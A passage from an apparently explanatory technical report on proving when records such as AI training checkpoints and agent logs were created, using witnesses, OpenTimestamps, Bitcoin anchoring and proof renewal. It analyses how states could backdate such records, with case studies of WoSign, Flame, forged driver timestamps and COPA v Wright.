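Witnesses can also block the log by refusing to sign. If six refuse or lose their connection, the nine that remain are too few to make a new head valid. With *N* witnesses and a quorum of *q*, a split view takes 2*q* − *N* corrupt witnesses and a false date takes *q*. To block the log, *N* − *q* + 1 witnesses must fail to sign.

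| Required out of 15 | Corrupt witnesses for a split view | Corrupt witnesses for a false date | Refusals that block the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 12 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 |

Requiring ten of the 15 witnesses is a reasonable compromise, close to the classical rule cited by Syta and colleagues that a group must have more than three times as many members as traitors. With a bare majority of eight, one dishonest witness could help split the log. Requiring all 15 would let any one witness, or the government above it, stop the laboratory from dating its records.

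The arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent. If a state had an independent one-in-five chance of corrupting each of the 15, it would get five or more about one time in six, and ten or more only about once in 9,000. Split views are therefore much the easier attack, so it is still worth having readers compare witnessed heads. If one company supplies the software for all 15 devices, however, a state that corrupts its updates could control the whole group at once, whatever the quorum. A verifier should therefore count the separate organisations and governments behind the witnesses rather than the number of devices.

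### Keys stolen later

Anyone who steals a witness's key can backdate cosignatures, just as someone who steals a time-stamping authority's key can backdate its tokens. Verifiers can reject future dates but not old ones, since a genuine cosignature from 2026 will also be old in 2036. By then a state may have stolen or bought ten of the 15 keys. It could start from the log as it stood on day 11, add a forged root for day 12, and sign the new branch with each of the ten keys, using dates from 2026. This could happen even if all ten witnesses were honest when the run took place.

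IPng Networks plans to change its witnesses' keys every year. Replacing keys regularly helps because a thief can't steal a key that its owner has destroyed, but outsiders can't confirm that the owner destroyed every copy.

The witnesses may be unable to contradict the forgery, because the protocol requires them to keep only the latest head for each log. In 2036, a witness may have no record of what it signed on day 12. Syta and colleagues recommended that witnesses publish logs of everything they cosign. These logs also have to reach other people, or they will have the same weakness as DigiNotar's own logs.

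This is easy to arrange. In the running example, 15 witnesses produce 1,350 cosignatures in 90 days, about 3.3 megabytes in the larger format, which any foreign library could store. Someone can also combine each day's 15 cosignatures in a small Merkle tree and print its root in a newspaper. Years later, only a genuine cosignature will have a path of four digests to a value printed in 2026. Publication also protects an honest laboratory if its witnesses' keys are later stolen, because the published cosignatures remain valid evidence. After a theft, though, the verifier can rely only on the date of publication, so a bound accurate to within minutes widens to a day, or to a week if the newspaper appears weekly.

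## Anchoring the digest in a blockchain

Anyone who steals a witness's key can produce a signature with any past date, because signing takes almost no computing work. Bitcoin, the digital currency, protects its history by requiring a lot of it. It records payments in a chain of blocks, and computers called miners compete to add the next one. A miner builds a Merkle tree over recent transactions and puts the root into an 80-byte header, along with the hash of the previous header, the time and a number that it can vary. It keeps changing that number and hashing the header until the hash falls below a target. The network adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks so that a new block appears about every ten minutes.

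Anchoring a record means placing its digest in a block of a proof-of-work blockchain. Producing a valid block header requires computational work, which anyone can check almost instantly. Each header contains the hash of the one before, so a forger adding a record to an old block would have to redo the work for that block and every block after it.

### How OpenTimestamps works

A separate Bitcoin transaction for every record would be expensive. OpenTimestamps, free software that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced in 2016, lets many users share a single transaction. Suppose the operator in the running example wants to anchor its root for day 12.

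1. The operator's software appends 16 random bytes to the root and hashes the result, so the servers can't recognise the root.
2. It sends this digest to an aggregation server, which builds a tree over all the digests it received in the same second and passes the top value to a calendar server.
3. The calendar server promises to anchor that value and to keep the finished proof available. Within about a second, the operator has a provisional proof that contains the calendar's address.
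4. The calendar server combines many such values into one and puts it into a Bitcoin transaction, which a miner includes in a block.
5. A few hours later, the operator's software asks the calendar for the rest of the path and saves it with the proof.
6. A verifier who has computed the day's root repeats the steps listed in the proof. Each step adds some given bytes before or after the current value, or hashes it. The final result must equal the Merkle root in the header of the block that the proof names.

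The calendars are free and need no registration, according to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*, and anyone can instead pay for a transaction directly. The number of records hardly matters. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd used the system to stamp the archive's 750 million files.

### What the proof relies on

A dishonest calendar can't create a false date, because it can't put a digest into a block that already exists. It can only fail to anchor the digest or withhold the rest of the path. Todd's software reduces this risk by using two calendars at once. As with Guardtime's stamps, someone abroad should also hold a copy of the stamp that they can complete.

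A finished proof relies on SHA-256, the miners and the verifier's copy of the block headers. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) sets strict rules for checking those headers. It is a draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, by the founder of a company that sells anchoring. One of its examples is an AI laboratory that must convince a regulator it didn't backdate its model weights. The draft requires the verifier to check the work in the whole chain of headers itself, because a website that displays Bitcoin blocks gives no evidence that the work was done. The headers of the first 942,485 blocks take up only about 75 megabytes. Fassbender admits that his own published checking tool relies on a single website that displays blocks, so by his rules it can't confirm any proof.

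Proofs in this format may shorten a digest to 160 bits, as the proof for Todd's sample file does. A state acting as the prover could make the roughly 2<sup>80</sup> attempts needed to find two records with the same 160-bit digest. Fassbender's draft rejects proofs that shorten the digest this way and accepts only SHA-256.

OpenTimestamps also sets no limit on the length of a path, so an operator can hide a trillion versions of a log under one value. Fassbender notes that a proof doesn't mark where the operator's own tree ends and the calendar's begins. The verifier must therefore get the day's root from another source, such as the foreign recipients of the numbered series, and use the anchor only to date it. Fassbender recommends anchoring a root together with the log's name, its size and a reference to the previous root, because 32 bytes alone don't show what they belong to.

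### How precisely a block dates a record

An anchor proves that a record existed before a certain block. The clock time is less certain, because the miner writes it into the block's header. Other computers on the network accept the block only if its time is later than the median of the previous eleven blocks' times and no more than about two hours ahead of their own clocks.

Only a block time that is too early can undermine a no-later-than bound. If the last eleven blocks came at ten-minute intervals with correct times, their median is an hour old, so a single dishonest miner can date a block almost an hour early. Miners who find most of the blocks could keep the median further behind the real time. But if the headers show less time than has really passed, the next difficulty adjustment makes mining harder, and anyone who watched the blocks arrive would notice the lag. *Coinbugs* (2021),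 a catalogue of blockchain software flaws, describes the opposite manipulation, the "time warp" attack, in which miners make more time appear to have passed so that mining becomes easier.

Block times are often wrong, but usually not by much. *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2018) found that 13,618 of the first 500,000 blocks (2.7%) were dated earlier than the block before them, about 1,000 of them by more than ten minutes. The paper takes the errors as a sign that some miners enter inaccurate times on purpose. Chen, Feng and Huang (2025), in *Bitcoin*, found 1,670 such cases among 425,376 blocks from 2016 to 2024 (0.4%). These counts miss most errors, since a block dated five minutes early usually still has a later time than the one before it. Todd estimates that a block's time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day.

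Outsiders can date blocks much more precisely by recording when each one arrives. Chen and colleagues compared when four monitoring computers received the same 12,659 blocks. The earliest and latest arrivals were at most 38 milliseconds apart for half of the blocks and at most 362 milliseconds apart for 99% of them. A foreign archive that logs arrivals can therefore date a block to the second, but other people have to trust its log.

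Szalachowski (2018), in *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps*, combines Bitcoin with a time-stamping authority to bound when a block appeared. When a block appears, the verifier has the authority stamp its header, then publishes a digest of that stamp in a Bitcoin transaction. Once the next block includes the transaction, the verifier has that block's header stamped too. The second block must have appeared between the two stamped times, so its time is known to within about ten minutes.

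Delays in anchoring also make timestamps less precise. If miners find blocks at random with an average gap of ten minutes, about one gap in 400 lasts more than an hour, which happens roughly every three days. The calendar usually adds a few hours of delay. These delays hardly matter for the operator's daily roots, but they do matter when someone needs to prove that one event came just before another.

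### A plan anchored after the first results

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (October 2026), Gracia measured whether official corrections to EU laws, internet standards and scientific papers had reached the public datasets used to train language models. In one legal dataset, 1,989 of 2,082 corrected errors still appeared in their original form.

Researchers often write down their plans before seeing any data, to show readers that they didn't adjust the question to fit the answer. Gracia did this for every step of the study, then hashed the plan and the scripts and anchored the digests with OpenTimestamps. For four steps, the block anchoring the digest came before the first results. For three others (classifying the errors by severity, a search for copies on the web, and a test of a legal language model), the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results.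 Gracia acknowledges that his own logs are the only evidence that the plan came first for these three.

The late blocks don't suggest that he wrote the plans afterwards, since a wait of that length is normal and he apparently started work before the anchor was complete. But the blockchain can't rule out that someone in his position looked at the first results and then changed a threshold or a prediction. The intervals are also uncertain because they compare a time written by a miner, which may be wrong by an hour or more, with a time from Gracia's computer.

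For the other four steps, the anchors show that the plans existed by a certain block, but the times of the results still come from the study's own logs. Gracia wrote the starting values for his random draws into the plans. If he had instead waited for the block and used its hash to draw the samples, nobody could have known them before the plan was fixed. The search rule behind the main figure failed its first check, and Gracia changed it without anchoring the new version. He reports all of this himself and describes the plans as a way to trace what he did, not as proof of bold predictions.

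An AI developer that wants to show it set its safety thresholds before testing a model should wait for the block that anchors the thresholds' digest, then include that block's hash in the test. A stamp from a time-stamping authority would also help, since it arrives within seconds. Readers would then have to trust the authority for the time to the minute and Bitcoin for the date.

### Rewriting a year of Bitcoin

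To backdate a record by a year, a state would have to put its digest into an old block and redo about 52,560 blocks (144 a day for 365 days). Chen and colleagues measured an average interval of 585 seconds between blocks, which raises the number to about 53,900. Bitcoin's software follows whichever valid chain contains the most work, so the forged chain would have to overtake the real one while miners were still extending it.

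Suppose the state controls a share *s* of all mining power and the total stays constant. If it wants to go back by a period *g*, the time it needs is

*t* = *g* / (2*s* − 1)

| State's share of mining power | To backdate by one day | To backdate by one year |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50 days | 50 years |
| 60% | 5 days | 5 years |
| 75% | 2 days | 2 years |
| 90% | 30 hours | 15 months |

A state with less than half of the mining power can succeed only by luck. If its share is 45%, its chance of ever catching up is about 30% from six blocks behind, but less than one in a trillion from a day behind. Fassbender requires six blocks, including the one that holds the digest, before he accepts an anchor, and calls this a risk threshold. A verifier facing a state should wait a full day, since the delay doesn't matter for records that nobody will check for years.

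The latest header contains the difficulty *D*, and a block at that difficulty takes about *D* × 2<sup>32</sup> hashes on average. The whole network therefore computes about *D* × 2<sup>32</sup> / 600 hashes a second. The header that Todd prints for block 358,391, from May 2015, gives a difficulty of about 4.9 × 10<sup>10</sup>, or 2.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> hashes per block. A year of blocks at that difficulty would take 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> hashes, which about 21,000 of the mining chips that Cankaya and colleagues describe could compute in a month. The work done in 2015 therefore no longer protects a record from that year, and the record depends on all the work that miners have added since.

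A state that built its own machines would need twice the capacity of the existing network to backdate a record by one year and finish within a year. If its machines were no more efficient than everyone else's, replacing that year's 52,560 blocks alone would use as much electricity as the whole network used in that year.

Taking over existing machines would be easier. Most miners belong to pools, which share rewards among their members and usually choose the contents of each block. A government with authority over the largest pools might direct more than half of the mining power without owning any of it. But members can switch pools once they notice, so this could sustain an attack for hours but hardly for years. A state would have the best chance of sustaining a longer attack if most of the world's mining machines were on its territory, where it could seize them. A verifier should therefore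 check where the machines are as well as who runs the pools.

Even a successful rewrite would be obvious, because the hash of every block from the forged one onward would change. Any archive that had saved the original headers, which take up only 4.2 megabytes a year, could show that a different chain existed before.

### Blocking the digest or isolating the verifier

A state may find it cheaper to keep an opponent's digest out of the chain. If miners with 60% of the computing power leave out the transaction that carries it, the other miners will still include it after an average of 25 minutes. But if the majority also refuses to build on any block that contains the transaction, the digest will never get in.

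Miners can censor a transaction only if they recognise it. OpenTimestamps transactions carry their data in a field meant for that purpose, so miners could block them all. Szalachowski suggests writing the digest into a payment's recipient field instead, so that the transaction looks like any other payment. This field holds only 20 bytes, so a full 32-byte root would need two. He also mixes a secret random value into what he anchors, because a censor who could guess the digest would know which transaction to block.

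A state that controls a verifier's internet connection can also deceive the verifier by hiding the true chain. Backdating then takes much less work, because the forged chain no longer has to overtake the true one. Bitcoin adjusts its mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks and lowers it by a factor of up to four if the blocks appear to have come slowly. The state could start from a block a year old, mine 2,016 blocks at full difficulty and date them over eight weeks instead of two. The next 2,016 would take a quarter of the work, the next a sixteenth, and so on. The forged chain would reach the present date with about as much work as 2,700 ordinary blocks, or 5% of the work in a real year. A state with a tenth of the world's mining power could do this in about six months.

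Running one's own Bitcoin software doesn't help if all its connections pass through the state's network, because the forged chain would seem to satisfy every rule. But the forged year would have only about 13,000 blocks. A verifier could detect the forgery by asking someone outside that network for the number and hash of a recent block, which that person could read out over the telephone or print in a newspaper.

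### Chains that depend on old keys

Some blockchains, including Ethereum since 2022, use proof of stake instead of mining. Participants called validators deposit coins and sign new blocks, and a validator that signs two conflicting blocks loses part of its deposit. This penalty gives no protection once a validator has withdrawn its deposit, because the validator can still sign with its old key and has no deposit to lose.

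A state that bought or stole enough old keys could therefore go back to a time when they were valid and sign a different history from then on. It could do this in an afternoon, using almost no electricity. Computers that had followed the chain throughout would reject the new version, but one that joined later couldn't tell from the signatures alone which history was real. It would have to start from a recent block hash provided by someone it trusts. As with stolen witness keys, the remedy is to publish the latest block hash regularly where the state can't change it, in a newspaper or in Bitcoin.

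### Chains run by a state or consortium

On a permissioned blockchain, only approved organisations may add blocks. Such a chain is fast and cheap, but its history is only as reliable as those organisations. A government that can give orders to enough of them can have them sign a new history with old dates. Fassbender's draft excludes such chains. A ledger qualifies only if nobody can change it unnoticed, anyone can read it, no single party controls it, and outsiders can check a proof without the anchoring service's help.

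China's internet courts, which hear disputes about online business, use blockchains to preserve evidence. The Beijing Internet Court's chain, Tianping, is run by courts, notaries and approved companies. It can be useful in a dispute between two Chinese companies, since neither controls it. It can't provide independent evidence in a dispute with the Chinese state, just as a chain run by American agencies and their contractors couldn't in a dispute with the United States. A consortium with members in several rival countries would be stronger, but it would then work like a group of witnesses.

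Che, Du and Gao (2026), from three Chinese universities, point out in *TimeMark* that timestamping a text written by a language model shows only when someone registered it, not when the model wrote it. They propose hiding the time in the text's choice of words, using a secret key that changes over time. A secure device supervised by a regulator holds the keys, and nobody can work out an old key from a newer one. This should stop a company from backdating its model's output, but not a state that controls the regulator.

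### Anchoring the logs of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software, produce records much faster than a training run does. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system for proving later what an agent did. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which safety rules applied, whether a person approved, what actually ran and what changed. The entry also lists the documents and software the agent used and any other agent that gave it the task. Each entry contains the digest of the one before. The recorder groups every 100 entries into a Merkle tree, hashes the tree's root with the hash it produced for the previous tree, and sends the 32-byte result to a blockchain.

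Recording an action took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Most tests used invented workloads, and the only real ones were five programming tasks totalling 38 actions. The researchers measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network and estimated the price from assumed fees. Anchoring 100,000 actions in groups of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a "layer 2", a cheaper chain that settles its accounts on Ethereum. At these rates, the 90 daily roots in the running example would cost about $620 on Ethereum and 21 cents on a layer 2.

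In the tests, the full system caught every change, deletion, reordering and split history. The records' own chain of digests missed edits to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Only the anchors exposed the split histories, since both versions were internally consistent. The researchers staged all the attacks themselves and didn't compare the system with a time-stamping authority or a public log, which they acknowledge may be cheaper for parties that have agreed in advance on whom to trust.

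Agent Flight Recorder protects better than OpenTimestamps against a state that prepares many versions of a log. An OpenTimestamps digest doesn't show who anchored it, so a state can anchor two logs without anyone noticing. In Agent Flight Recorder, a small program on the blockchain publicly stores each numbered value under the recorder's account. If the same account sends two values for one number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of cheating. The verifier has to know the right account beforehand, because otherwise the state could open a second one.

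Two details would need attention before a state's rivals relied on the system. When a tree isn't full, the software repeats the last entry, the same flaw as in Bitcoin's trees, so the verifier must know how many entries to expect. Many layer 2 chains rely on a single company to order their transactions. That company could delay an anchor, but the sender can usually bypass it by submitting the transaction through Ethereum.

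The recorder also can't anchor actions it never sees, and an operator could hold back a value while editing the entries that haven't yet been anchored. At one action a second, with a value sent after every 100, the operator normally has less than two minutes to do this. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outside party watch for late anchors, which is simple when the values arrive on a fixed schedule.

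## Checking a record years later

Suppose ten years have passed since the training run in the running example. A verifier wants to know whether the checkpoint dated 14:00 on day 12 existed that day. The operator kept its files and sent out a root every evening, and foreign archives, witnesses and libraries kept what they received.

### The procedure

1. Obtain the original. The operator hands over the exact bytes of the checkpoint, the entry's secret random value and other fields, and its inclusion path. The verifier works on a copy, so that nobody can later blame the check for damage.
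2. Recompute the digest. The verifier uses its own software and follows the format description that the operator committed to on the first day. Hashing two terabytes at 1.5 gigabytes a second takes about 22 minutes.
3. Follow the path to the day's root. It must have exactly six digests, and its turns must match the entry's place in the tree. If the places run from 0 to 63, place 14 is 001110 in binary, so the way down from the root goes left twice, right three times and left once.
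4. Find that root in sources the prover doesn't control. The verifier gets it directly from the archives, the log, the newspaper or the blockchain. If the operator supplies both the file and the value to compare it with, the check proves nothing.
5. Read off the two time bounds.
6. Look for gaps and contradictions, both within the record and between it and the other records.

If the digests don't match, the verifier can't tell from the digest alone whether someone forged the file or a disk flipped one bit in it. The operator can limit the effect of such accidents by splitting each checkpoint into 2,000 one-gigabyte pieces and building a small hash tree over them. If one piece is damaged, the other 1,999 still pass.

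In step 5 the verifier may have several pieces of evidence for the same root. For day 12 they might look like this:

| Evidence | Time it supports | Who could have falsified it |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon value in the entry | Not before 13:59 | The beacon's operators, if they knew it early |
| Token from a time-stamping authority | By 20:00:01 | The authority, or anyone with its key |
| Ten witness cosignatures | By 20:06, the latest of the ten | All ten witnesses, or thieves of their keys |
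| Bitcoin block | By about 23:00, give or take a few hours | Miners with most of the computing power |
| Newspaper | By day 14 | Someone who could replace every copy |

A verifier who trusts the authority can place the entry between 13:59 and 20:00:01. One who trusts only print has to extend that interval to day 14. The wider interval is enough for most disputes about a training run. The verifier should also compare the dates. If the token is dated day 12 but the first newspaper value that covers the root appeared eight months later, someone probably made the token after day 12.

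The last step usually takes the longest. The verifier asks about every missing number in the series and compares the compute log with the checkpoints. It also looks for anything too new for its date, such as a software version released in August that appears in a log from May. Weights can contain similar evidence. If a model restored from a May checkpoint can name the unexpected winner of a June election, someone trained it later. A record can also be suspicious because it is too tidy. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a run of this length would stop seven or eight times a day, so its log should show some repeated hours.

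An anachronism is strong evidence of forgery, but the lack of one shows little, since the forger may simply have been careful.

### Evidence that expires

Most evidence of a record's date becomes harder to check over time, though a digest printed in a newspaper doesn't. A time-stamping authority's certificate expires, and some years later the authority may stop publishing its list of revoked certificates. A verifier then can't tell whether the key was still good on day 12. Timestamping companies, calendar servers and certificate logs may have closed, and old checking software may not run on new computers.

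The operator can avoid most of these losses by collecting the evidence while the services still exist. For each day, it needs the token with its certificates and the revocation list, the cosigned log head with the path to it, and the paths to the newspaper value and the Bitcoin block. The evidence for all 90 days is about five megabytes, most of it cosignatures, so the operator can leave copies with libraries in several countries.

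### Renewing a proof

Saved evidence is no use once someone can forge it, which may happen if a thief steals the authority's key or cryptographers break the hash function. Haber and Stornetta propose stamping the record again, together with its old proof, before the old method fails.

Call the record *x* and its old certificate *c*. To renew *c*, the operator asks a newer system for a certificate *c′* that covers the pair (*x*, *c*). Suppose the operator stamped the record with SHA-256 in 2026 and renewed the stamp with a newer hash function in 2036, and somebody breaks SHA-256 in 2041. From then on, a forger might be able to produce a false SHA-256 certificate dated 2026. But *c′* shows that *c* already existed in 2036, when nobody could have forged it, so *c* is genuine and its date still holds.

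The new stamp, *c′*, has to cover both *x* and *c*. If it covered only *c*, a forger who had broken SHA-256 might find another file that matches the digest in *c*, and *c′* would support that file just as well. If it covered only *x*, it would show that the record existed in 2036 but would not protect the earlier date. A renewal after 2041 would come too late, because the operator could have forged *c* the day before the renewal.

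RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007 for keeping such evidence in archives, distinguishes two kinds of renewal:

- In a timestamp renewal, the archive hashes the old timestamp and has the result stamped again. This is enough when only the signature is at risk, for example because the authority's certificate is about to expire. The archive doesn't have to touch the original files. In the example it could put all 90 tokens into one tree and send a single request.
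- In a hash-tree renewal, the hash function itself is at risk, so the archive must read every original again. It hashes each one with a new function, adds a digest of all the earlier timestamps for that file, hashes the two together and has the result stamped.

A verifier then checks that each new stamp in the series was made before the previous one failed. Rereading the 4,320 terabytes of checkpoints takes about 31 hours, because all 155 drives can run at once and each 28-terabyte drive reads 250 megabytes a second.

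A rival state holds the tokens and digests, so it can renew the signatures on its own, but only the prover has the files needed to renew the hashes. A prover that regretted its records could therefore neglect the renewal, wait for SHA-256 to weaken, and then dismiss the old digests as forgeries. An agreement could set dates for renewal. A simpler precaution is to compute every digest and every tree with two hash functions from the first day, as Surety did with its fingerprints. SHA-256 and SHA3-256 would suit because they have quite different internal designs, and the operator would send 64 bytes a day instead of 32.

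### When hash functions break

Hash functions have usually weakened over years, with public warnings. Researchers published the first collisions for MD5, once the most common hash function, in 2004. Its successor SHA-1 lasted until 2017, when a team from the Dutch research institute CWI and Google produced two different PDF files with the same digest. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin carried out a stronger attack on SHA-1, in which they chose how two files began and then found endings that gave both the same digest. The attack used 900 graphics cards for two months, and they estimated that repeating it on rented hardware would cost about $45,000.

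Collisions help only a forger who prepares both files. Even for MD5, nobody has published a practical way to write a file that matches a digest somebody else has already made. An honest company's MD5 digest from 2003 therefore still dates its document. But when the prover is the suspect and made the digest, as in this example, the verifier must assume that the prover prepared two files as soon as it could.

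SHA-256 is much stronger. It mixes the data in 64 rounds, and by 2024 researchers had found practical collisions only for versions cut down to 31. Quantum computers threaten it less than they threaten signatures. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out the secret keys behind RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which most time-stamping authorities use, and then sign tokens with any date. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for finding a file that matches a 256-bit digest, would still need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Tokens will therefore probably fail long before Merkle paths and newspaper values do, which is another reason to print the tokens' digests in a newspaper now.

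The renewal rule depends on knowing when the old method broke, and a state may know before the public does. One example is Flame, a spying program that researchers found in 2012 on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread through local networks disguised as a Microsoft update, with a signature that Windows accepted.

Microsoft ran a licensing service that issued certificates automatically and still hashed them with MD5. The makers of the Flame malware prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, one harmless and one that could sign software. Microsoft's service signed the harmless one, and the signature was also valid for the other. The attackers had to predict the serial number and the time that the service would write into the certificate, because both affected the digest.

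Researchers had publicly demonstrated the general weakness in 2008, when they used MD5 collisions to make a false certificate authority. But the cryptographer Marc Stevens found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. *The Washington Post*, citing unnamed Western officials, attributed Flame to the United States and Israel. Neither government has confirmed this.

A dishonest prover could create two files with the same digest, have the innocent one timestamped, and later present the other. Counting digests would not reveal the second file, because the two share a digest. Operators should therefore renew timestamps years before the first public collision in the hash function, without waiting for an official deadline.

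### WoSign

The retirement of SHA-1 also produced one of the best-documented cases of backdating by an authority. Browser makers and certificate authorities had agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2016, and browsers enforced the ban by rejecting any SHA-1 certificate with a start date on or after that day. As Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* explains, however, the authority chooses the start date itself, and nothing in the cryptography ties it to the time of signing. Some customers had old equipment that only worked with SHA-1, and an authority could serve them by writing in a date from December 2015. (Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and decides which authorities it accepts.)

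Researchers at the security company Computest discovered the practice by accident in June 2016, while testing an automatic certificate service of StartCom, an Israeli authority. They changed one setting in their request and received two SHA-1 certificates signed by the Chinese authority WoSign and dated 20 December 2015. They had ordered the certificates themselves, so they knew the date was six months too early. WoSign (2016) confirmed in a report that it had issued them on 23 and 28 June. On 24 August Gervase Markham, who led the inquiry for Mozilla, published this and other complaints in *Incidents involving the CA WoSign*. WoSign then uploaded its 2015 certificates to public logs, and Thijs Alkemade of Computest searched them for others with false dates. Investigators eventually counted 62 dated 20 December, including the two test certificates.

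There was cryptographic proof of backdating for only a few certificates. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists three that contain log timestamps from 4, 5 and 18 January 2016. An authority has to obtain these timestamps before it signs the finished certificate, so WoSign must have signed the last of the three on or after 18 January. This assumes that the log's clock was right, but the clock would have had to be weeks fast for WoSign's dates to be correct.

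Three more certificates contained log timestamps from 31 December 2015. These show that WoSign had dated the certificates about eleven days too early, but not that it had missed the deadline. All six certificates were of a premium type that got special treatment in Chrome only if they contained log timestamps, which explains why WoSign included timestamps that exposed the false dates. Of the 898 premium certificates with log timestamps that WoSign had issued over its whole history, all but these six had a start date within 51 hours of the log timestamp.

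The remaining 56 certificates had no log timestamps, so Mozilla had to infer their real dates.

WoSign had made all 62 certificates from a template with a fixed expiry date, and Mozilla found 939 certificates of this kind. Their start times almost always fell within office hours on Chinese working days, with a visible dip at lunchtime, so employees seem to have approved them by hand. But the 62 certificates were dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday, and their start times were scattered over all 24 hours. Either the staff had worked around the clock that Sunday, or the software had changed the date but not the time of day.

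In 2016, WoSign also issued SHA-256 certificates to some of the customers who had SHA-1 certificates. For congfubao.com, the log timestamp in the SHA-256 certificate was 17 seconds later than the one in the SHA-1 certificate, so WoSign evidently made both on 5 January. Most of the other pairs had no log timestamps to compare, and Mozilla called them only a hint of backdating. If those SHA-1 certificates were also backdated, the practice continued until at least June.

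**Log numbering.** The 8 September version of Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* (2016) also used the order of entries in WoSign's own log. The certificates' start dates rose roughly in step with their entry numbers up to number 109,149, where they reached 31 December. The next 64 certificates were dated 20 December. Mozilla inferred that the log showed the real order of issue, but later removed the argument from the page. The argument was weaker than it looked because WoSign had uploaded its 2015 certificates in bulk, so the order may have shown only how its database listed them. WoSign could also have sorted them by date before uploading them.

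The most persuasive circumstantial evidence involved a customer, the Australian payments company Tyro. Tyro's SHA-1 certificate from another authority expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro appeared in a public log. StartCom had issued it with a start date of 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. Mozilla had seen its combination of old and new StartCom formats in only one other certificate, also for Tyro. Israeli company records showed that WoSign had owned StartCom since November 2015, which both companies had denied.

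On 16 September WoSign admitted to backdating eight certificates, the six with log timestamps and the two that Computest had ordered. It blamed software faults and said another 47 certificates were normal orders. Mozilla published the Tyro evidence ten days later, and on 7 October WoSign admitted to 64 backdated certificates, as Markham (2016) summarises in *WoSign*. Some had been made intentionally through a route built for the purpose, and others were triggered by faults. The chief executive, Richard Wang, had approved the Tyro certificates, and the company said it would remove him.

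Mozilla then stopped trusting new certificates from both companies. But according to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Firefox treated a certificate as new if its start date was after 21 October 2016, and the two companies still wrote those dates themselves. Mozilla relied on a threat to withdraw all trust permanently if it found more backdating. In the discussion that Markham had opened, Matt Palmer proposed treating a certificate's earliest log timestamp as its real date and rejecting any certificate without one. Google came closer to this proposal than Mozilla did. According to Whalley's *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Chrome would accept older certificates only if they met its logging rules or belonged to known customers.

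The evidence against the 56 certificates was convincing because WoSign had been careless. If its software had chosen times during office hours on December weekdays, there would have been no peak, and the only evidence would have been the test certificates, the twins and the Tyro case. WoSign's admission settled the matter, but a state under no commercial pressure might never admit to backdating.

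### Forged dates on Windows drivers

Drivers are programs that connect Windows to a computer's hardware. Many have complete control of the machine, so Windows accepts those only with a valid signature. Since version 1607 of Windows 10, developers have had to submit new drivers of this kind to Microsoft. Microsoft made an exception for drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015, so that older equipment would keep working.

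In 2023 security researchers at Cisco Talos reported that attackers were using this exception to load thousands of new malicious drivers. The attackers signed the drivers with old certificates whose secret keys had leaked, using free tools that made the signing software record a false date. One of the drivers, which Talos named RedDriver, took over its victims' web browsing.

One of the tools normally leaves its maker's name in the signature, with the words "Fake Timestamp Responder" where a real authority's name would be. Talos could therefore recognise forgeries made with it, although a skilled attacker can change both. The other tool leaves no trace in the file. A driver also contains its compilation date, which reveals a forgery if it is later than the signing date, but attackers can change this too. Microsoft responded by blocking the leaked certificates, which doesn't require telling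 true dates from false ones.

The check failed because Windows accepted signing dates that no trusted outsider had confirmed. In one case Talos found, Windows showed a warning in the signature's details but still loaded the driver. Attackers could not have obtained a 2015 timestamp from an honest authority years later, so strictly requiring one would have stopped even the tool that leaves no trace.

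### COPA v Wright

Forgers can also backdate ordinary documents. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed for years to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), a group of technology companies, asked the English High Court to declare that he wasn't. Wright produced notes, drafts and program code that he said dated from before Bitcoin's release in January 2009. In 2024 Mr Justice Mellor ruled that Wright was not Satoshi and had forged documents on a large scale to support his claim.

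Several of the documents contained things that didn't exist on the dates they bore. Code dated 2007 used chrono, a part of the C++ programming language, and chrono's designer, Howard Hinnant, testified that it was not available then. Other files used fonts that had not yet been released, or contained traces of the writing aid Grammarly, which was also too recent. A handwritten note dated 2007 was on a notepad that the manufacturer did not print until later.

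Records held by other people revealed more. Wright said he had written Bitcoin's founding paper in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and offered the source files as proof. He had kept them on Overleaf, an online editor that saves each document's history. That history showed that he had adjusted the files in November 2023, a few months before the trial, until their layout resembled the published paper. Forensic experts for both sides also agreed that someone had tampered with a disk image that Wright presented as a copy from 2007.

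Anachronisms like these set a no-earlier-than bound, because a document that uses a font can't be older than the font, but they depend on the forger's mistakes. Someone who set back the clock on an old computer, used only software of the time and stayed offline would have avoided most of them, and the court would have had to rely more on Wright's answers as a witness. Satoshi set such a bound deliberately by including a headline from *The Times* of 3 January 2009 in the first Bitcoin block, so nobody could have made the block earlier.

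| Forged dates | What exposed them | How a more careful forger could have escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Six WoSign certificates | Log timestamps inside them, 10 to 28 days after the claimed date | Leave out the log timestamps and lose the special treatment in Chrome |
| The other 56 | Computest's own orders, the Sunday peak, twins, and finally an admission | Spread the dates over working hours, and admit nothing |
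| Drivers signed with the first tool | Names left in the signature | Change the names |
| Drivers signed with the other tool | Sometimes the compilation date | Change that date |
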